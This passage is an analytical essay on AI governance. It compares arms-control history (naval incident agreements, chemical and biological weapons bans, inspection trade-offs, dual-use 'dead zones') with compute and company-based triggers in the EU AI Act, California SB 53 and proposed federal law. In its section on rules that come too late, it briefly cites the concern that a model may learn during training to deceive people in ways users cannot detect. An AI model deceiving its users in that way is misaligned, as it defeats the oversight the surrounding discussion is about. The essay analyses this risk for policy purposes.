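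| Cybersecurity standards | Poor security practices | Companies | Auditors notice missing practices more easily than weak defences | Fines; access to customers | Time to fix the problem, then fines or lost business |

Formal penalties explain little about how well states keep a rule. The US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement has no penalties, and both navies have mostly kept it. Syria lost its vote at the OPCW, but Assad's government went on hiding munitions. Penalties work more reliably within a country. A US regulator can close a laboratory or fine a power company because both are subject to US law, but nobody has that power over the United States or China.

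Rules on objects and rules on behaviour also differ in who holds the evidence of a breach. Inspectors look for banned objects, such as undeclared uranium, in places the suspected state controls. A forbidden act usually leaves evidence with its victim, such as a hacked company or a ship that had to swerve. Behaviour rules can therefore work with fewer inspectors, but they depend on victims noticing the act and being willing to report it.

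### Behaviour rules and technical change

Klyman and Piliero expect rules on behaviour to last longer than limits on a technology. The naval rules of 1972 and the general ban on chemical weapons support this view. The chemical weapons ban covered Novichok agents before anyone had listed them. Lamberth and Scharre, in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, add the ban on blinding lasers, which forbids the use of lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently but does not limit a laser's power. That ban has worked so far.

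But Lamberth and Scharre also describe behaviour rules that failed when technology changed. Maritime law once required a submarine to surface, give warning and take a merchant ship's crew on board before sinking the ship. Germany tried to obey this rule early in the First World War, but a surfaced submarine was vulnerable even to a lightly armed merchant ship. An early ban on poison gas covered only gas released from projectiles, so Germany could release chlorine from canisters at Ypres without violating the ban's wording.

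A rule about behaviour seems to last when obeying it continues to bring little disadvantage. A captain whose ship carries missiles instead of guns still loses nothing by not aiming at a passing vessel, whereas a submarine commander who surfaced to obey a rule could lose his boat. Promising that an officer will approve every target an AI system selects is a small disadvantage while battles move at human speed, but it would be a much larger one if the enemy's systems chose targets in seconds.

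Some capability rules have also lasted. The IAEA's threshold for plutonium still makes sense because the physics has not changed, while compute thresholds go out of date as training methods improve. How long a rule lasts therefore depends at least as much on how fast the thing it regulates changes as on whether it restricts a capability or an act.

### Visible breaches and few parties

Lamberth and Scharre find that arms control is easier when few countries need to take part, the rule is simple and each side can check on the other. They cite political scientist James Morrow's study of 48 wars between states from 1900 to 1991, which found that when one side broke the laws of war, the other almost always did the same. Lamberth and Scharre think states comply mainly because they fear that response, and that this fear matters more than whether an agreement is legally binding.

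The US-Soviet naval agreement fits this pattern well, since it had only two parties and they could usually see each other. The US-China arrangements at sea fit it poorly, because dangerous intercepts of American aircraft increased even though these arrangements also involve two parties and visible encounters.

The bombing of cities in the Second World War is a more troubling exception. Germany and Britain at first attacked only military targets. In August 1940 German bombers flew off course and hit central London. Britain bombed Berlin in reply, and Hitler then ordered the Blitz. There were only two main parties, but the visibility of the breach helped to end the restraint because Britain could see the damage but couldn't tell that it was accidental. An AI agent that breaks into a foreign network by accident could cause the same misunderstanding.

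The ban on nuclear weapons in orbit is an exception in the other direction. As far as anyone knows, every state bound by it has complied, even though there are many of them and nobody can easily inspect a satellite. They had little to gain from breaking it. Easy inspection and a small number of parties help governments keep a rule they already want, but don't give them a reason to want it.

### Secrecy and the gain from cheating

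The secret Soviet biological weapons programme is the clearest example of a norm failing because a government could hide its work and expected to benefit from it. American leaders, by contrast, thought such weapons were militarily useless. Whether a government cheats depends on how much it thinks it would gain, which other governments may not know.

Rules have also failed when the violation was not secret or brought no obvious gain. Syria used chemical weapons in attacks that the world learned of quickly, and Russia protected it at the Security Council. The US Army's Dugway Proving Ground shipped live anthrax for years because its staff believed the bacteria were dead. Deterrence does little to prevent that kind of mistake, and AI developers can also be wrong about whether a system is safe.

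A norm on military AI is still harder to maintain when states can hide violations and gain a lot from them. Lamberth and Scharre note that many armed forces regard AI as "game-changing", and that an AI-guided weapon can look the same as an ordinary one. They also point out that states give up weapons more easily before they rely on them, so a limit on military AI may become harder to negotiate as armies adopt it.

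### The trade-off in inspection

States seldom agree to inspections, even though inspections seem to be the obvious remedy for secrecy. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that the main obstacle is a trade-off between transparency and security. An inspector who sees enough to confirm that a country is keeping an agreement may also learn how to attack that country.

They analyse a state that might secretly arm and a rival that wants to stop it. A simplified example with invented numbers shows the reasoning. Suppose a secret programme has a 10% chance of producing a weapon in a given year. The rival will certainly find out if the programme succeeds, and its spies have a 20% chance of noticing an unsuccessful attempt. The weapon would be worth 50 to the state and the programme costs 1. If exposed, the state would lose the benefits of the agreement, worth 10.

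- Expected gain from cheating: 0.1 × 50 − 1 = 4
- Expected loss with spies alone: (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2) × 10 = 2.8
- Expected loss if inspectors raise the chance of noticing to 90%: (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9) × 10 = 9.1

The state would cheat if only spies could catch it, but not if it had to admit inspectors. However, inspections must also be safe for the state that admits them, because a rival that learned enough about its military might do better by attacking than by keeping the agreement. The two sides cannot make a deal if any inspections that reveal enough to deter cheating would also reveal too much to be safe.

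Iraq faced this problem after the Gulf War. To confirm that it had ended its weapons programmes, inspectors needed to enter Saddam Hussein's palaces and question the Special Security Office, which had hidden the programmes. That office also protected Saddam, and the United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. Iraq therefore had a reason to obstruct inspectors even when it had no weapons to hide, but senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence that it was hiding weapons. Coe and Vaynman think this contributed to the 2003 war.

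The great powers had a similar difficulty between the world wars. They limited battleships without inspections because spies and newspapers could follow a ship that took years to build. Limits on armies and air forces would have required inspectors, and Britain refused to accept them. It feared that inspectors would reveal how few supplies it had, which would make France doubt Britain's promise to defend France.

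Negotiators can sometimes ease the trade-off between verifying compliance and protecting secrets. In the 1980s the United States proposed inspections of Soviet missile sites "anytime, anywhere", then realised that it could not accept the same inspections at home. The two countries later agreed to narrower inspections in a treaty banning intermediate-range missiles. At one factory, a sensor could show whether a missile leaving the site was of the banned type without revealing the design of other missiles.

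Coe and Vaynman suggest that a third party could help by telling each side only whether the other was complying. Both sides would have to trust it to keep everything else secret. Companies as well as governments would need to trust an AI inspectorate in this way, since a single visit might reveal military work, trade secrets and the weak points of a data centre.

### Two features of dual-use technology

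Inspections are more dangerous for some technologies than for others. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) explains the difference with two features of a technology. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell its military uses from its civilian ones, and integration is how widely the armed forces and the economy use it.

When military and civilian versions of a technology look alike, a state needs closer inspections to detect cheating. If the technology is also widely used, those inspections reveal more about the inspected state's other activities. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination a "dead zone" for arms control. They tested the idea on 24 technologies, some of which changed category over time.

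| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Long-range missiles since about 1970. Agreements face few technical obstacles. | Warships and aircraft. States can agree if they restrict inspections or rely on their own intelligence. |
| **Hard to tell apart** | Nuclear material. States need close inspections but can tolerate them. | Cyber weapons, drones, modern biotechnology, and satellites since about 1970. Agreements usually fail. |

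Space technology moved into the dead zone as it developed. In the 1960s American intelligence could generally tell a scientific satellite from one that carried a nuclear weapon, so the Outer Space Treaty needed no inspections. By the late 1970s a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it. Soviet negotiators wanted a ban on anti-satellite weapons to cover the American Space Shuttle, and three rounds of talks failed. The United States refused to include the shuttle, but struggled to find a way to prove that it was not a weapon. Armed forces and businesses also depended on satellites by then, so close inspections would have exposed many other secrets.

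The Biological Weapons Convention is the only agreement Vaynman and Volpe found in the dead zone, and they consider it flawed because states cannot verify compliance. Chemical weapons are a mixed case because the armed forces have few uses for them, but the civilian chemical industry is very large. This helps to explain why inspectors can visit chemical plants but must protect companies' trade secrets.

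This theory also changes the lesson of the nuclear comparison. Klyman and Piliero describe a clear line between peaceful and military nuclear work, which AI lacks. Vaynman and Volpe think the line is much less clear, because a plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs. The two views are compatible for a country that runs its reactors on imported fuel and enriches nothing. But where a country enriched uranium, inspectors had to look closely, and governments could accept this because a nuclear plant reveals little about the rest of a country's military. West German officials worried in 1967 that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets from their nuclear plants, but did not mention any wider military risk.

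The two theories explain one important case differently. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on a freeze on long-range missiles, yet they limited them in the 1970s. Coe and Vaynman credit better spy satellites. Vaynman and Volpe think the missiles had become easier to tell apart from space rockets, because both countries had moved the missiles into underground silos, while space rockets had grown larger and still took off from well-known sites. Both changes probably helped. For AI, better monitoring tools might be enough if Coe and Vaynman are right, but if Vaynman and Volpe are right, developers may also have to build permitted and restricted systems differently enough for inspectors to tell them apart.

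Vaynman argues in a 2026 book that uncertainty caused by political change, such as a new leader or social unrest, can make an agreement possible, according to New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"*.

### Where AI falls on the two scales

Vaynman and Volpe break distinguishability into four parts, and military and civilian AI are hard to tell apart on all of them. The chips in a military data centre can be identical to those in a commercial one. Developers can use the same training methods for both purposes. Armed forces can run a model in an ordinary-looking building. A user can switch a model from civilian to military work by changing its instructions, whereas turning a merchant ship into a warship takes months.

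AI also scores high on integration. People already use the same systems for office work, programming, medicine and intelligence analysis, and copying a trained model costs almost nothing. Vaynman and Volpe therefore place AI in the dead zone and expect attempts to control military AI to fail. They suggest managing behaviour instead, because a state can observe the effects of an act without inspecting the technology.

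Their evidence for this prediction is less direct than it looks, because they excluded technologies that are only components of weapons or only improve them, such as microprocessors and electricity. Much of AI belongs in that group, so they are applying their results to a kind of technology they did not test. They say that including the excluded technologies would seem to support their theory, since no agreements limit them, but add that states had little reason to want such limits. That is less true of AI, since many governments want to prevent at least some of its uses.

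An agreement can also cover only one part of a technology. Nuclear safeguards, for example, concentrate on uranium and plutonium. Hatz cites Baker's argument that verifying AI agreements may be manageable if inspectors focus on chips. A site that only trains large models would also be less integrated than AI as a whole, because inspectors there would see fewer customers and less military work.

Software remains a problem, as Lamberth and Scharre point out, because a state could pass an inspection and install a different program the next day. Inspectors might attach devices that report every change, but an ordinary update just before a war could then look like a violation. States could instead regulate behavior that others can observe. For example, they could require autonomous ships to keep a certain distance from other vessels, whatever software steers them. That would not work for AI in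 nuclear command, because rivals cannot watch the system operate.

### When a rule comes too late

The most serious objection to behaviour rules is that some harm is irreversible. If someone used AI to make a pathogen that killed millions of people, a government could punish the culprit but could not undo the deaths. Vaynman and Volpe concede that their recommendation has this weakness, since states would respond only after the damage. They think the risk may be tolerable because the alternative is an agreement nobody can verify.

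Frazier is less willing to accept it. In The Regulatory Review, he argues that governments can monitor a state's access to certain chemicals or technology, but not everyone who might use AI to design a pathogen. He wants controls in place before malicious people can exploit the new abilities. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) raise a related problem in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*. During training, a model may learn to deceive people, and its users will generally be unable to detect this. A rule about how people use the model would therefore come too late and apply to the wrong people.

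Defenders of behaviour rules can reply that a rule may apply before any harm occurs. The naval agreement forbids captains to aim weapons at a ship, so a captain who does so breaks it before anyone fires. A laboratory must stop work when a virus unexpectedly becomes more dangerous, even if nobody is ill. Rules could likewise require AI developers to test a model before releasing it, or to keep hacking agents off the public internet. Capability rules can also come too late, as Klyman and Piliero warn, because nobody can recall a model once people have copied it.

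This reply works for developers, which regulators can identify and which have a business to lose, but not for a terrorist who has downloaded a model and does not care about punishment. The best protection against that person is to keep the dangerous ability out of the published model, or to restrict something else the attack requires, such as synthetic DNA.

Whether governments should control access in advance depends on how bad a single breach could be. Society can survive some disinformation and correct part of the damage. Where one breach could cause a catastrophe, the case for such controls is much stronger, even though they also hinder researchers with good intentions.

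Better defences can move a danger from one group to the other. Frazier proposes systems that quickly identify engineered pathogens, spare capacity to make vaccines, and backup controls for power and water that attackers cannot reach over a network. If these measures made an attack survivable, governments could rely more on punishing attackers and less on restricting technology. Until the defences exist, a government that relies on punishment risks an attack whose damage it cannot reverse.

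### Triggers and duties in current AI law

Current AI laws mostly combine the two kinds of rule. A measure of capability or size determines whether a law applies, and the duties it imposes concern conduct.

Under the European Union's AI Act, the developer of a model above the 10²⁵ compute threshold can contest its classification with evidence of what the model can do, and the European Commission can itself designate a model, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). Compute is therefore a convenient first test, but classification ultimately depends on capability. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* lists the duties that follow from classification as notifying the Commission, assessing and reducing risks, and reporting incidents.

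California's SB 53 applies to anyone who trains a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and adds duties for developers with yearly revenue above $500 million, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The law itself, the California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage.

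Large developers must publish a plan for managing such risks and then follow it. A California Legislature analysis of the bill puts the maximum fine for breaking the plan at $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of the revenue of the smallest company in this group. Each company writes its own plan, so it can reduce its chance of a fine by promising less. Each year, starting by January 2027, the state's technology department must recommend whether to change the definitions.

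OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) finds similar duties in the California law, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, and proposes a federal law based on them. A US government centre would test the most capable models before release and recommend safeguards, but could not block a release. If the centre missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without waiting for the results. OpenAI would benefit, because the federal law would replace state rules on the same risks and leave the final decision with the company. Even so, the proposal shows how a capability test can lead to a duty of conduct, since the developer would have to publish the findings and explain what it did about them.

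### Regulating companies instead of models

Ball and Ramakrishnan would use a company's spending, rather than its models, to decide whether the law applies. Their sample law, published by the Carnegie Endowment, would cover a company that spent more than $1 billion in a year on general-purpose AI research and development. They offer the figure only as an illustration.

One argument against compute triggers is that training compute is hard to measure. Suppose a developer uses 9×10²⁵ operations to train a model and another 2×10²⁵ to generate its training data with an older model. The model exceeds California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations only if generating the data counts as training. Lawmakers would have to settle similar questions about failed training runs and models that keep learning after release. Different states might give different answers, and companies could design their training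 to stay just under the threshold.

A trigger that named dangerous abilities directly would also give developers a reason not to look for them, because a developer that found one in its model would bring itself under the law.

Some risks also come from the company as a whole. A developer might let a foreign government steal a valuable training method, or fail to notice an employee sabotaging its safety systems. A rule about individual models would cover neither. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers with banks, which the United States regulates largely as institutions because a failure inside a bank can make a safe product dangerous overnight. By contrast, what a drug manufacturer does after a drug leaves the factory seldom makes that drug riskier.

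They are equally critical of rules on how customers use AI. A 2025 Texas bill would have required risk assessments from companies that used AI in important decisions, such as hiring. An employer that advertised a job on social media might have needed one, because the platform uses an algorithm to select who sees the advertisement. Rules like this can burden thousands of ordinary businesses without addressing the dangers that arise inside the companies developing AI.

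A spending trigger would cover some companies that a revenue trigger misses. The sample law would cover a new laboratory that spends $2 billion on research and earns $100 million, but California would not count it as a large developer. A company might try to avoid either trigger by splitting into smaller companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan think regulators could prevent this by treating firms under common control as a single firm, as they already do with banks.

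Supporters of company-based regulation concede that if dangerous abilities spread to cheap models, many companies that could cause serious harm would fall below the threshold. Governments might then consider strict limits on who may possess or use powerful models, which would threaten personal liberty and might not work without cooperation between countries. Company-based regulation therefore suits a period when a few high-spending developers have the most dangerous systems. It would protect less well against a small group that obtained similar abilities a year later.

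### The risk of choosing convenient comparisons

Since none of the seven regimes matches AI closely, critics may doubt that comparing them is worthwhile. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* argues that AI differs so much from nuclear technology that policy based on the comparison is conceptually flawed. Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and reached a more favourable conclusion. She found that a comparison can be useful in three ways even when nobody can copy the rule:

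- It can supply concepts, such as deterrence, that help people describe how AI rivals might behave.
- It can warn of approaches that failed, such as a plan that rivals see as locking in one country's lead.
- It can make bold options easier to discuss, because governments once seriously considered international control of nuclear technology.

Hatz gives a persuasive account of how researchers use the nuclear comparison, but weaker evidence that their advice is right. She included only works that used nuclear history to make recommendations about AI, so their authors had already decided that they could learn from it. She also reports that no one can rerun historical events with one thing changed.

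Researchers draw different lessons from the early plans for international control of nuclear technology. Boudreaux and colleagues use the failure of the Baruch Plan to warn against proposals that preserve one country's advantage. Emery-Xu and colleagues use the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, a separate proposal from the same period, to argue that international control deserves another look. Both uses are reasonable, so the history of this period cannot settle which advice to follow.

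Writers can also choose the cases that suit their argument. Klyman and Piliero cite the 2015 cyber pledge without mentioning that by 2018 American officials had accused China of breaking it. They cite the US-Soviet naval agreement but not the less successful arrangements between the United States and China, the two countries they want to sign a new pledge. An opponent could just as easily cite the submarine rules and the bombing of London and leave out the naval agreement.

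Vaynman and Volpe reduced this risk by setting rules for which technologies to include and then examining every technology that met them. Most policy writers cannot do that much work, but they can look for the failed case that most resembles their successful one. Someone who recommends the US-Soviet naval agreement as a model for AI should be able to explain why similar US-China talks failed and why an AI agreement would not.
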